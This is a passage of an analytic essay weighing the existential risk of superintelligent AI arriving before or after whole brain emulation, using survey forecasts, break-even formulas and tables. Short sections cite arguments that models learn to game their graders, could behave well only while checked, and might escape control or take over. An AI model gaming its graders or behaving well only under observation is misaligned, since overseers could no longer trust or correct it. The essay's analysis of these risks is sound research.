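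The highest estimates are conditional. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), an economic model of competition between developers, uses a baseline 75% chance of catastrophe if they go at full speed. This figure comes from a 2026 estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, gave the same figure in 2025 for a takeoff with almost no safety effort. Participants in a 2011 workshop were already pessimistic, giving only about a 14% chance of success if AI came first.

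In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 survey question. Their median answer was 10%, and they varied far less than the researchers did. Their answers shouldn't count as 241 further opinions, because 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have published.

### Turning a forecast into q

By definition, q applies only if superintelligent AI arrives before any emulation. Forecasters rarely mention emulation, but AI is so far ahead that nearly all of them must be picturing a world in which AI comes first. The problem is that most questions leave open whether superintelligence arrives at all, so the answers average over worlds with and without it.

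If AI can cause an existential catastrophe only by way of superintelligence, then

reported risk = (probability of superintelligence) × q

and dividing the reported risk by the probability of superintelligence gives q. Take the researchers' 5% and suppose that superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving. Out of 1,000 worlds, 50 end in catastrophe, and all 50 are among the 800 that get superintelligence. Then q is 50/800, or 6.25%.

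The 80% stands in for the probability of superintelligence, but it comes from a forecast about artificial general intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defines this as affordable AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superintelligence is a higher bar, so its probability by 2100 is presumably lower, and a smaller divisor would make q larger. However, the 2023 question had no deadline, and superintelligence is more likely to arrive eventually than by 2100, which would make q smaller.

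The next table starts from a reported risk of 10% and shows how much the result changes with the divisor. The last column shows how much emulation would need to reduce AI risk to break even if p1 is 5%.

| Chance that superintelligence arrives in the period | q | Required reduction (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 47% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 37% |
| 50% | 20% | 21% |
| 25% | 40% | 8% |

Two people who both report 10% may therefore have values of q that differ by a factor of four. The correction matters most for short periods, because superintelligence is less likely to arrive in them. If Hubinger thought it had a 50% chance of arriving within his ten-year period, his answer would imply a q above 20%. People easily lose track of the period. Shendruk, for example, quotes Hubinger's words "within the next decade" but then restates the claim as a more than 10% chance of destruction by 2030.

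If part of a reported figure comes from weaker AI, it is a mistake to divide the whole figure. A respondent to the 2023 survey could reasonably have included the chance that a terrorist would use an ordinary model to design a pathogen that killed everyone. If such misuse accounted for one of her five percentage points, only four would belong to superintelligence, and 4% divided by 80% is 5%, so the two corrections would cancel exactly. Misuse of superintelligence itself does belong in q, for example if a government used it to make its rule permanent.

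*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 that asked four groups of experts to assume human-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to judge its long-run effect. The experts put the chance that it would be bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three, though only "extremely bad" meant an existential catastrophe.

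LEAP's rapid scenario works in a similar way. It already assumes AI at least as good as the best humans, so the 10% needs no further division. Suppose a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance and thinks 2% is the right risk in every other case. Her overall figure is

0.23 × 10% + 0.77 × 2% = 3.8%

and anyone who saw only the 3.8% would badly underestimate how dangerous she thinks powerful AI is. The 23% is a real figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, but not quite a real probability. It is the average expert's guess at the share of panel members who would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the difference.

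LEAP's question fits q less well in what it counts as a catastrophe. The world could recover from losing a tenth of its people, and forecasters seem to think it usually would. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2100, four times the figure for extinction. Dividing LEAP's 10% by four would give 2.5%. But q also includes takeovers that leave people permanently powerless without killing a tenth of them. Greenblatt and others who expect an AI takeover often think many humans would survive it, so for them q could be well above 10%.

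### The same emulation risk, opposite verdicts

The table below applies the formula to four estimates, with p1 fixed at 5%. The total is based on the illustrative assumption that emulation would cut the danger of AI by 30%.

| Basis for q | q | Required reduction (r) | Total (T) if r is 30% | Safer order if r is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' 2023 median, divided by 80% | 6.25% | 79% | 9.2% | AI first |
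| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 10% | 47% | 11.7% | AI first |
| Hubinger's 10%, divided by an assumed 50% | 20% | 21% | 18.3% | Emulation first |
| AI Futures Project, full speed | 75% | 1.8% | 54.9% | Emulation first |

The assumptions about emulation are the same in every row. At the researchers' median, emulations would have to remove nearly four-fifths of the AI risk to be worth having first, and few of the mechanisms that Salamon and Bostrom describe could be counted on to do that. At the AI Futures Project's figure, almost any reduction would be enough. The preferred order changes at a q of about 15%, and many of the estimates are close to that. A reported 10% is below that threshold if superintelligence is 80% likely and above it if superintelligence is 50% likely.

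The survey figures also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers to a version of the 2023 question from the audience at a Harvard event on AI risk. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. The wording differed slightly, with an added parenthesis about "unimpeded" AI development, and AI had advanced a good deal since 2023. But much of the gap is probably because people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are not typical. If the risk is 50%, the required reduction is about 5%.

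q also depends on how people build AI, and here the high estimates run into a difficulty. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, catastrophe has a 75% probability if developers race, but only 5.8% if they all follow a common rule. With p1 at 5%, the required reduction jumps from 1.8% to 85%. If the model starts from a 25% risk at full speed instead, the common rule brings the risk down to 3.8%. That is below p1, so no amount of help from emulations would be enough.

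These outputs depend heavily on assumptions about how much safety work achieves, and 5.8% is not a forecast. But there is a problem with wanting emulation first because racing is so dangerous. Emulation can overtake AI only if the world holds AI back for a long time, and a world able to do that probably wouldn't otherwise race at full speed. In that case 75% would be the wrong value for q, unless the restraint were temporary and the race resumed later, just as fast and with the world no better prepared.

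People in the AI industry doubt that such restraint is possible yet. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes a "real risk" that AI progress will outrun people's ability to understand or control it. They said that no company or country can easily slow down alone, and that the tools for slowing down together don't exist. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. So for now, the estimates that assume a race describe the more likely path.

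### What the evidence from 2026 can change

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, became more alarmed during the year. In September he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Forbes Australia. He gave no number, but a high risk over so short a period implies that q is at least as high. Calculating q means dividing that risk by the probability that superintelligence arrives within the three years, so any doubt about its arrival makes q larger.

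He argues that developers train models by rewarding high scores, and that models are learning to game the grading instead of helping people. A model that has learned to look good to its graders might behave well only while someone can check its work.

More encouraging research from Anthropic shows that good behaviour can spread to new situations, at least with the right kind of training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, published in May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. Giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself, but the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on that test, but separate audits showed no benefit.

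In December, Jack Lindsey wrote on behalf of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also reported progress on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses monitors based on these tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. This is compatible with the May results, which show that a method can generalise well but not that developers can count on it to do so.

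Suppose a finding is twice as likely in a world where superintelligence would go well as in one where it would end in catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, learning of it halves the odds of catastrophe. The reduction required from emulations is inversely proportional to those odds, so it doubles. With p1 at 5%, someone who started with q at 10% would move to 5.3%, and the required reduction would rise from 47% to 95%, which could all but end their interest in emulation first. Someone who started with q at 50% would move to 33%, and the required reduction would rise only from about 5% to 11%, which could leave their interest almost unchanged.

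Good results from today's models probably deserve much less weight than that. These models couldn't overpower their developers if they tried. A model that would always behave well might give the same answers on every test as one that would behave well only until it could safely stop, so we should expect both to pass. Tools for reading a model's internal activity could in principle distinguish the two, so their reliability matters a lot for q.

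Failures to generalise are more informative, because the step to superintelligence requires developers to train a model in situations they can check and then rely on it in situations they can't. If training often fails to carry over from one ordinary context to another, there is less reason to expect it to carry over to those situations. But Lindsey's statement describes the methods of 2026, and developers might find better ones before anyone builds a superintelligence, possibly with the models' help.

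## Whether promoting emulation would bring it first

Even if T is lower than q, funding emulation research might not make the world safer. The money might not change which technology comes first, might speed up AI as well, or might help someone build neuromorphic AI, which may be even riskier.

In an online comment, Shulman distinguished the risk under each order from the effect of trying to change the order, partly because nobody knows how hard it is to find the algorithms that AI needs. If emulation arrived first without special effort, AI would probably have turned out to be hard, and people would have had a long time to prepare for it. A donor who pays for brain scanners doesn't make AI harder. If she succeeds in bringing emulation first, AI may still follow a year later, so she shouldn't expect her world to be as safe as one in which AI took a long time to arrive.

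Bostrom adds in an endnote that promoting emulation can change the order only if AI would otherwise arrive slightly earlier. If emulation would come first anyway, promoting it only makes it come sooner. Bringing emulation forward by four years would put it first if it were three years behind AI, but not if it were twenty years behind. This is why one of his four conditions for promoting emulation is that the two technologies would arrive at about the same time.

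### The 2011 workshop

The Singularity Institute held a two-day workshop after its 2011 Singularity Summit. Most of its staff and a few outsiders spent more than ten hours considering whether to speed up emulation, and pooled their estimates. Salamon, who had presented her hopeful case for emulation that year, wrote the workshop's report with her colleague Luke Muehlhauser.

The group put the chance of success at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first, whether or not its builders had tried to make it safe. If everything short of success is an existential catastrophe, q is 86%. Dai wondered whether the 14% included partial successes, such as an AI that filled the universe with mindless bliss, in which case q would be higher still. With q at 86% and p1 at 10%, emulation would need to reduce the AI risk by only 1.8% to break even. Even so, the group's tentative best guess was that humanity should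 not accelerate emulation.

They thought neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before emulation. One reader of the report couldn't see why, since a model of a neuron, like a transistor, is not a mind. Another replied that evolution has shaped neurons for building intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to connect them, and that researchers will be able to simulate its simpler parts long before the whole.

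The participants' deciding argument against promoting emulation was that it would, if anything, bring superintelligence sooner, and that having less time to prepare would lower the chance of success. Dai asked whether the same argument counted against speeding up ordinary AI research, and Muehlhauser agreed that it did.

The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how the group had collected its estimates. An online critic added that none of the participants seemed to be an academic neuroscientist, which may have affected the result. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, said that the colleagues who knew the most neurobiology thought it would be hardest to get neuromorphic AI from a partial emulation, and those who knew the least thought it would be easiest. He expected a successful emulation to make safe AI "tremendously easier". His institute leaned weakly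 towards emulation, while the workshop had leaned weakly against it, and the critic concluded that there was no strong case for pushing in either direction. By 2014, a manager at the institute was describing a widespread consensus there for slowing all AI research, and thought emulations might be less safe than AI designed on mathematical principles.

### What partial emulations would give to AI

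In the 2026 post *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, the AI safety researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen develops the worry about by-products into a general argument. He says researchers can't finish an emulation without first making partial ones, meaning anything that captures some of what makes human brains powerful. A partial emulation needn't talk or resemble a person, and a very accurate long-term model of one neuron would qualify. AI companies are better placed than anyone to use such discoveries, so he thinks solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm. He also thinks a research programme is much more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

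He expects a long middle stage because the parts of the problem differ so much in difficulty, and researchers will solve the easier ones first. Some brain regions are easier to reach than others, some cell types are rare, and some processes take milliseconds while others take days.

Researchers may also be tempted to fill gaps in the brain model with machine learning, adjusting the unknown parts until the whole performs well. Benson-Tilsen thinks this would make the program more capable without making it much more human, because it is easier to find a rule that works than the rule a human brain uses. The result might behave like a person for thirty seconds, then behave less and less like her as it learned in an inhuman way. That weakens the hope that it would inherit human motives.

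He considers several ways to avoid the problem:

- **Secrecy.** One well-funded project could do all the work and publish nothing until it had a complete emulation. He doubts that a project of this size and length could prevent leaks.
- **Copying without understanding.** Engineers could copy a whole brain and never study how its parts work. But he expects them to need shortcuts that depend on understanding, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex and train it.
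- **Leaving out learning.** A model of the brain's fast electrical activity alone might reveal little about how brains learn. It would also stop resembling a person within minutes, and he thinks a one-minute human would be about as useful as a language model.

Benson-Tilsen concedes that AI seems to have taken few ideas from neuroscience so far, which he attributes to neuroscience's limited progress. That is possible, but we would see the same thing if AI engineers had little to learn from brains. They probably have something to learn, since children learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model needs. Investors seem to think so too. Benson-Tilsen cites Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding, where one neuroscientist hopes to discover "the core algorithm" of the brain. He adds that if Flourish succeeded, an emulation project would have fewer dangerous secrets left to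 reveal and might become worth trying.

At the 2019 workshop that Wiley describes, Koene warned that emulation research might reveal the crucial insight for a superintelligent AI that nobody would otherwise have built. After discussing it, he and Sandberg reached the more reassuring conclusion that the research might not help AI very much. Wiley's reason is that builders could copy a brain without understanding its algorithms, a claim that Benson-Tilsen largely disputes. A scribe can copy a book in a language they can't read because every letter is visible, but brain researchers don't yet know which details they have to copy. Finding out will probably teach them something about how brains learn.

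### Which part of the research to support

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, agrees with Benson-Tilsen about projects that aim at a full human emulation. But since 2023 he has argued for mapping the connections between neurons, which would be part of such a project. He thinks the cortex runs a fairly uniform learning algorithm, which is what AI developers would want to copy. Small laboratories have already studied pieces of cortex in great detail, so developers would learn little from a map of the whole brain that they couldn't learn already.

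Byrnes wants the map to reveal the circuitry behind innate human drives such as compassion and loneliness. By his account, this circuitry consists of a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, and researchers carefully characterise about ten more each year. At that rate, characterising 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A map would show which groups to study first, and what researchers learned might help them give an AI a similar kind of concern for people. He imagines a basic map of the human brain by 2040 or 2050.

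Benson-Tilsen is less confident that anyone can tell safe research from dangerous research in advance. He points out that people have often accepted a little AI progress because they expected a lot of safety in return, and the tradeoff turned out badly. Byrnes thinks this history justifies suspicion but not a refusal to look at each proposal. He seems right, but his argument doesn't show that emulation should come first. If Byrnes's research succeeded, it would lower q by making de novo AI safer, and emulation first would then be less attractive.

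Bostrom also prefers work on scanning to work on models of neurons, because scanning is less likely to produce neuromorphic AI. Hanson has the opposite preference. In *Hurry Or Delay Ems?* (2011), he argues that the arrival of emulations will be least disruptive if computing power is the last of the required technologies to mature, and most disruptive if models of brain cells are. He would therefore hurry cell models most and scanning less, and would slightly delay the computers. He can favor this order because he thinks a single machine is unlikely to take over the world suddenly.

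Bostrom and Hanson are addressing different dangers. Bostrom's choice reduces the chance of neuromorphic AI, but if scans accumulate while the models lag behind, emulation may arrive abruptly, which would raise p1. Hanson's choice makes a gradual arrival more likely but gives AI developers more they could use. Scanning may also not be the main obstacle. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* identifies the rules by which neurons change over hours and days as the critical uncertainty, and reports that almost nobody is working on them. If those rules are the main obstacle, studying them would do the most to bring emulation closer, but it is also the research that Benson-Tilsen fears most.

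### A simple model of a push

A push for emulation can move some probability away from AI first and towards other outcomes. Let a be the probability that it moves to emulation first, and b the probability that it moves to neuromorphic AI first. If neuromorphic AI carries a risk n, the push lowers the total risk when

a(q − T) > b(n − q)

The left side is what promoting emulation gains by making emulation arrive first instead of AI, and the right side is what it loses by making neuromorphic AI arrive first instead of other AI.

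Suppose q is 40%, p1 is 10% and r is 30%, which makes T 35.2%, and suppose n is 50%. Suppose also that a push for emulation raises the chance that emulation comes first by 2 percentage points and the chance that neuromorphic AI comes first by 3. Out of 10,000 worlds, 200 more get emulation first, and about 70 of those end in catastrophe instead of 80. Another 300 get neuromorphic AI first, and 150 of those end in catastrophe instead of 120. The push prevents about 10 catastrophes and causes 30, so it does net harm even though emulation first is the safer order.

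This push would help only if it moved at least 2.1 times as much probability to emulation as to neuromorphic AI. The table gives this minimum ratio of a to b for other estimates, with q still at 40% and p1 at 10%.

| Reduction in AI risk from emulation (r) | n = 45% | n = 50% | n = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | no ratio suffices | no ratio suffices | no ratio suffices |
| 30% | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
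| 50% | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

In the top row, emulation first is the riskier order, so bringing it about can't reduce the risk. In the lower rows, the answer depends on a ratio that nobody has measured. For someone as worried about AI as the 2011 group, neuromorphic AI can add less risk, because no risk can exceed 100%. If q is 86% and p1 and r stay the same, T is about 64%. Promoting emulation would then reduce the risk at any ratio above about 0.6, even if neuromorphic AI meant certain doom.

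A push for emulation may bring AI sooner even when it doesn't change which comes first. The formula leaves this out, though it settled the question at the workshop. In the example with q at 40%, suppose the push produces no neuromorphic AI but hastens ordinary AI enough to raise its risk by a tenth of a percentage point. There are then 9.8 extra catastrophes in the 9,800 worlds where AI still comes first, slightly more than the 9.6 that the push prevents in the other 200. A small loss of preparation time can therefore matter as much as a change of order, because it affects nearly every world.

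### How far behind emulation is

Promoters of emulation have recognised most of these difficulties. According to Foresight Institute's *Foresight Neurotech Workshop 2023* (2023), emulation can overtake AI only if AI is not extremely close, a concerted effort can speed emulation up a great deal, and that effort does not create other risks or ethical problems.

Much work can remain after an animal's wiring is known. Researchers have had a complete diagram of the roundworm's nervous system for nearly four decades, but nobody has yet emulated the animal faithfully. In 2024, researchers finished a diagram of the adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. *The Promise and the Paradox* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company Eon Systems ran a model of a fly's brain inside a simulated body. The model had 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses, the junctions through which neurons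 signal, and the simulated fly walked, groomed, fed and navigated in real time.

*The Promise and the Paradox* calls this the first whole-brain emulation to control a simulated body. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, also from 2026, says that emulating a whole fly is still out of reach. The two may be using different standards. A researcher quoted by the McGovern Institute, a brain research centre at MIT, says scientists have no agreed definition of a good enough emulation. An emulated fly that walks convincingly might still not learn or remember as a real fly does, and a human emulation would need those abilities before anyone could trust it with AI safety research.

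Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and take 20 electron microscopes about five years. Having people correct the computer's tracing of the connections would cost another $7–21 billion. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain. In one sample of human cortex, experts spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron on corrections, and at that rate a whole human brain would take some 300 billion hours.

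AI is already reducing the proofreading, and newer microscopes could make scanning far cheaper. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that a human scan would cost roughly $100 billion with electron microscopes, and perhaps $4 billion with an optimised version of a method that swells the tissue so that light microscopes can see the synapses. Learning how neurons change over time may be harder. The methods that show a synapse in enough detail destroy it, so researchers can't use them to follow the same synapse over time. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine them at different stages. A million such measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million might cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many an emulation would need.

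Schons, who co-wrote the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, suggests that a convincing mouse emulation could come in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions, if researchers first succeed with a brain of under a million neurons. He calls these estimates optimistic and allows that the mouse could take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer. According to the report's guide, any claim about larger brains is speculative because the evidence so far comes only from millimetre-sized animals. The human emulation Schons describes also seems to be a generic brain that couldn't learn, not a copy of a particular person, so an emulation that could do what Salamon and Shulman hoped for would come even later.

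Fewer than 500 people in the world work on brain emulation, and their funding is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year. AI receives hundreds of billions, roughly 10,000 times as much. In theory, a billion dollars would advance emulation research by a decade or more at its present rate. But such a small field would need years to hire people and build laboratories, and even a decade of progress would probably leave it behind AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts almost no useful effect if human-level AI is less than five years away.

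In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, Sandberg and others discuss a bolder plan, a proposed crash programme, and identify barcoding as something that could block it. This technique labels each neuron with its own DNA sequence, so that researchers could read the connections by sequencing instead of tracing them in images. To use it on a human brain, they would have to infect all 86 billion neurons with a virus while the person was alive.

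At present, then, a is close to zero, but b may not be, because AI developers could use partial results straight away, before emulation is complete. Emulation's best chance of arriving sooner is help from AI, a possibility Bradley and Saad (2025) mention in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*. But help from very advanced AI would come too late to put emulation first, unless governments stopped AI development short of superintelligence.

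Bradley and Saad imagine such a world to illustrate an ethical argument, not as a prediction. After AI disasters in the 2030s, governments ban more advanced systems, and by 2080 a company is building the first human emulation. The company averages brain scans from thousands of volunteers, then adjusts the result by trial and error, through the equivalent of millions of years of brain activity, until it thinks coherently. The emulation isn't a copy of any real person. Even a fifty-year pause might therefore end in a mind whose motives its makers had to shape and test, much as AI developers do now.

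*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates what a donor could achieve by preparing for a pause of this kind. It assumes that emulation takes a year to build once human-level AI exists, and that $100 million spent beforehand would shorten that year by about 0.3 months. The same money would bring AI forward by about a day. Saving 0.3 months matters only if the pause would otherwise have collapsed just before the emulations were ready. If the pause has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, and the work takes T₀ months, the chance that finishing Δ months earlier makes the difference is about

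hΔ × e^(−hT₀)

This is highest when the pause lasts about as long as the work on average. With T₀ at 12 and Δ at 0.3, the maximum is 0.9%, and the post uses 0.3% because the timing is unlikely to be ideal. It then assumes a 10% chance that emulations would be useful, a 10% chance of a pause if they would be, and a ten-point reduction in existential risk if they arrive in time. Multiplying these together gives

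0.3% × 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.0003%

or three chances in a million of preventing an existential catastrophe. The inputs are guesses, and a donor who thought a pause was likely could reasonably get a figure several times higher. But the calculation includes no cost for neuromorphic AI. If neuromorphic AI is ten percentage points riskier than other AI, a 0.003% chance that the money brings it first is enough to cancel the whole benefit.

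## What changes when the risks are linked, delayed or uncertain

The formula for T treats emulation and AI as two events with nothing between them. In reality an interval would separate them, lasting anything from days to centuries, and a war or an engineered plague could ruin the world before anyone built AI. People might also decide never to build it. Let h be the probability of an existential catastrophe during the interval from something other than the two transitions, and let s be the probability that the survivors then build superintelligent AI. The total becomes

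T = p1 + (1 − p1)[h + (1 − h)s·p2]

This extension and the worked examples below are our own. The extension gives the same answer as Bostrom's formula if h is zero and s is 100%. Here p2 means only the risk if people do build AI. The earlier p2 also allowed for the chance that they never would, so estimates of it need that allowance removed before they can be used here.

### The interval between the transitions

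Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk grows with the time spent in a certain condition, such as a soldier keeping his head above the parapet. A step risk comes from a transition and ends when the transition is over. Its size may hardly depend on speed, just as running across a minefield twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. p1 and p2 are mainly step risks, but h is a state risk, so an estimate of h means little unless it specifies a length of time.

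Natural disasters add almost nothing to h. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) infer from humanity's survival for at least 200,000 years that the annual chance of natural extinction is likely below one in 87,000. At that rate, the chance over thirty years would be about 0.03%. War and new weapons add more, but Bostrom thought in 2014 that an existential catastrophe within a decade was very unlikely if technology stayed as it was. The Great Filter argument gives some reason to doubt this, because it suggests that something other than AI stops most civilisations.

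Some dangers of an emulation era might also arrive faster in calendar time. Asteroid strikes would be no more frequent, but emulations running at 1,000 times human speed could go through 4,000 years of politics in four calendar years. If each of those subjective years carried a 0.01% risk of a ruinous war, h would be about 33%. The extra subjective time that gives safety research a head start could therefore also give emulations more time to fight. The danger is much smaller if one patient team runs fast while everybody else stays at human speed.

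The next table gives T for different values of h and s in a close case from earlier, where q and r are 30% and p1 is 10%. AI first carries a 30% risk in this case.

| Interval risk (h) | AI certain to follow (s = 100%) | s = 75% | s = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.9% | 24.2% | 19.5% |
| 2% | 30.3% | 25.7% | 21.1% |
| 5% | 32.5% | 28.0% | 23.5% |
| 10% | 36.0% | 31.8% | 27.5% |

If AI is certain to follow emulation, developing emulation first loses its advantage when h reaches about 1.5%. If there is a one-in-four chance that AI never follows, that threshold rises to 7.7%.

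A treaty could lower s, or at least delay AI until people had vetted the designs. Bostrom sees large gains from such an agreement but doubts that anyone could easily verify it, because digital minds designing a new AI might leave hardly any physical trace. Inspectors could question officials using a reliable lie detector, but an official could order the cheating and then have her memory of the order erased. An agency strong enough to enforce the treaty against any signatory would in effect be a singleton, though this is somewhat less worrying if its founders are more competent than any present government, as they might be. Without a treaty, the interval could be very short, because research would move at the emulations' speed. Bostrom imagines a second breakthrough taking days, hours or even minutes. In that case h would be small, but there would be little time to lower p2.

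The table treats h and s as separate, but refusing to build AI means staying in the interval. Sandberg's *Survivorship curves and existential risk* shows that the chance of survival falls exponentially when the annual risk is constant. At 0.1% a year, a civilisation has a 63% chance of ruin within 1,000 years. Sandberg adds that indefinite survival is possible if the risk falls fast enough. If the 0.1% halved smoothly every century, the total risk over all future time would be about 13%. A world that gave up superintelligence for ever would need its risk to fall in this way, and would also need to flourish, since permanent stagnation is itself an existential catastrophe.

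Sandberg concludes that we may want to put off indefinitely any transition that doesn't reduce ongoing risks. Superintelligence probably would reduce them. Bostrom expects a well-built one to remove nearly all natural risk and much of the risk from accidents and war. People who survived the transition to emulation would therefore have to decide when to launch it. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the risk from AI against the background hazard and finds that the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of that hazard. If AI has an 80% chance of going well and the hazard is 0.1% a year, waiting another year is worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points. That is a small improvement, so cautious survivors would often have reason to wait.

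In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) give reasons to move faster. Acceleration shortens the time spent at each level of technology, and a richer society is willing to sacrifice more for safety. An emulation economy might become rich very quickly. But they also find that acceleration can raise the total risk if policy fails badly enough, and a race among emulation companies to build AI could be such a failure.

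Waiting for emulation also adds risk. If the world held AI back for thirty years so that emulation could catch up, a 0.1% annual hazard would ruin about 3% of worlds during the wait. In the close case above, that raises the total risk for emulation first from 28.9% to 31.0%, slightly worse than building AI at once. Thirty years of preparation might lower p2 enough to make emulation first the safer order again.

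### When both risks have the same cause

A government that couldn't stop companies from racing to build emulations would probably have the same trouble with AI. Suppose half of all possible worlds are competent and face a 5% risk at each transition, while the other half face 35%. The average risk at each transition is 20%, and the total risk is 33.75%, compared with 36% if the two risks were independent.

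Suppose half of 1,000 worlds are competent. Emulation ruins 25 competent worlds and 175 incompetent ones, leaving 475 and 325, so the competent share rises to 59%. AI then ruins about 24 of the remaining competent worlds and 114 of the incompetent ones. The risk from AI in worlds that survive emulation is therefore about 138 in 800, or about 17%.

The surviving worlds are more competent on average because the emulation transition removed many of the worlds that would have handled AI badly, not because any world became safer. Anyone who compared their 17% with a q of 20% would calculate an r of 14% and might wrongly credit emulations with making AI safer.

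This selection effect alone cannot make emulation first the safer order. If emulation doesn't change how dangerous AI is in each world, every world that AI would have ruined is still ruined, either by AI or earlier. In the example, putting emulation first raises the risk from 20% to 33.75%.

A shared cause can reduce the risk that emulation adds, because the worlds emulation ruins are mostly ones that AI would have ruined anyway. If both risks are 20%, the total is 20% when the same worlds fail at each transition and 40% when no world would fail at both. In a less extreme example, the risk averages 10% for emulation and 30% for AI. Half the worlds are competent and face risks of 2.5% and 5%, while the rest face 17.5% and 55%. Emulations then have to cut the AI risk within each world by about 20% to break even, compared with 26% if the risks were independent.

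Surviving emulation is weaker evidence of competence when the risk from emulation was low. Suppose competent worlds face a 1% risk from emulation and incompetent ones 3%, while the AI risks remain 5% and 35%. The AI risk among survivors is then 19.8%, almost the same as before emulation. People who think emulation is very safe therefore shouldn't take much encouragement from surviving it.

The risks could also be anti-correlated, as the Great Filter and unfriendly AI are in Miller's (2018) model in *When two existential risks are better than one*. This might be true of emulation and AI if their outcomes depend on how centralised power is. A tightly controlled world would find it easier to prevent an AI race but harder to avoid a permanent tyranny run by copies. If controlled worlds face a 35% risk from emulation and 5% from AI, and open worlds face the reverse, the total risk is 38.25%. The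 AI risk among worlds that survive emulation rises to almost 23%, so surviving emulation would be mildly bad news about AI.

Surviving emulation could also make people more competent, if they used it as practice for AI. Bostrom thinks experience helps most with problems such as avoiding war, where nations can learn from smaller conflicts. He thinks it helps less with controlling a superintelligence, which requires foresight and theory and has no good precedent. Practice with emulation might therefore lower the AI risk within each world by improving regulation, but it would teach people much less about controlling a mind far more intelligent than their own.

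### Averaging over uncertain estimates

Suppose a forecaster thinks making AI safe is equally likely to be fairly easy or extremely hard, and puts q at 10% if it is easy and 90% if it is hard. With p1 at 10% and r at 30%, the risk with emulation first is 16.3% if safety is easy, 6.3 percentage points higher than with AI first. If safety is hard, the risk is 66.7%, 23.3 points lower than with AI first. The average risk is 41.5% for emulation first and 50% for AI first.

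She would still favour emulation first if she thought safety was probably easy, as long as she saw more than about a 21% chance that it is hard. At 25%, for example, she thinks there is a 75% chance that AI first is the safer order, but emulation first still has the lower average risk, at 28.9% compared with 30%. This is because emulation first reduces the risk much more if safety is hard than it increases the risk if safety is easy.

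T rises linearly with q when p1 and r are fixed, so she can use her average q of 50%. Averaging the required reductions gives the wrong answer. Emulation would have to remove 100% of the AI risk if q is 10% and 1.2% if q is 90%, which averages to about 51%, but the true requirement at a q of 50% is 11%.

Averaging q and r separately can also mislead if the two are linked. If AI is extremely hard to make safe, emulated researchers might fail as well. Suppose r is 50% when safety is easy but only 10% when it is hard. The averages of q and r are the same as before, but the average risk of emulation first rises to 48.7%, and nearly all of its advantage disappears. If the two values of r were swapped, so that emulations helped most when safety was hard, the average risk would be 34.3%. The case for emulation first therefore depends heavily on how useful emulations would be if safety is hard.

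The forecaster would do better still if she could find out whether safety was easy or hard before choosing an order. She would choose AI first if it was easy and emulation first if it was hard, and her average risk would fall from 41.5% to 38.4%. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates writes that the probability that alignment turns out to be easy is the best early way to tell low-risk worlds from high-risk ones, and that few people have tried to estimate it.

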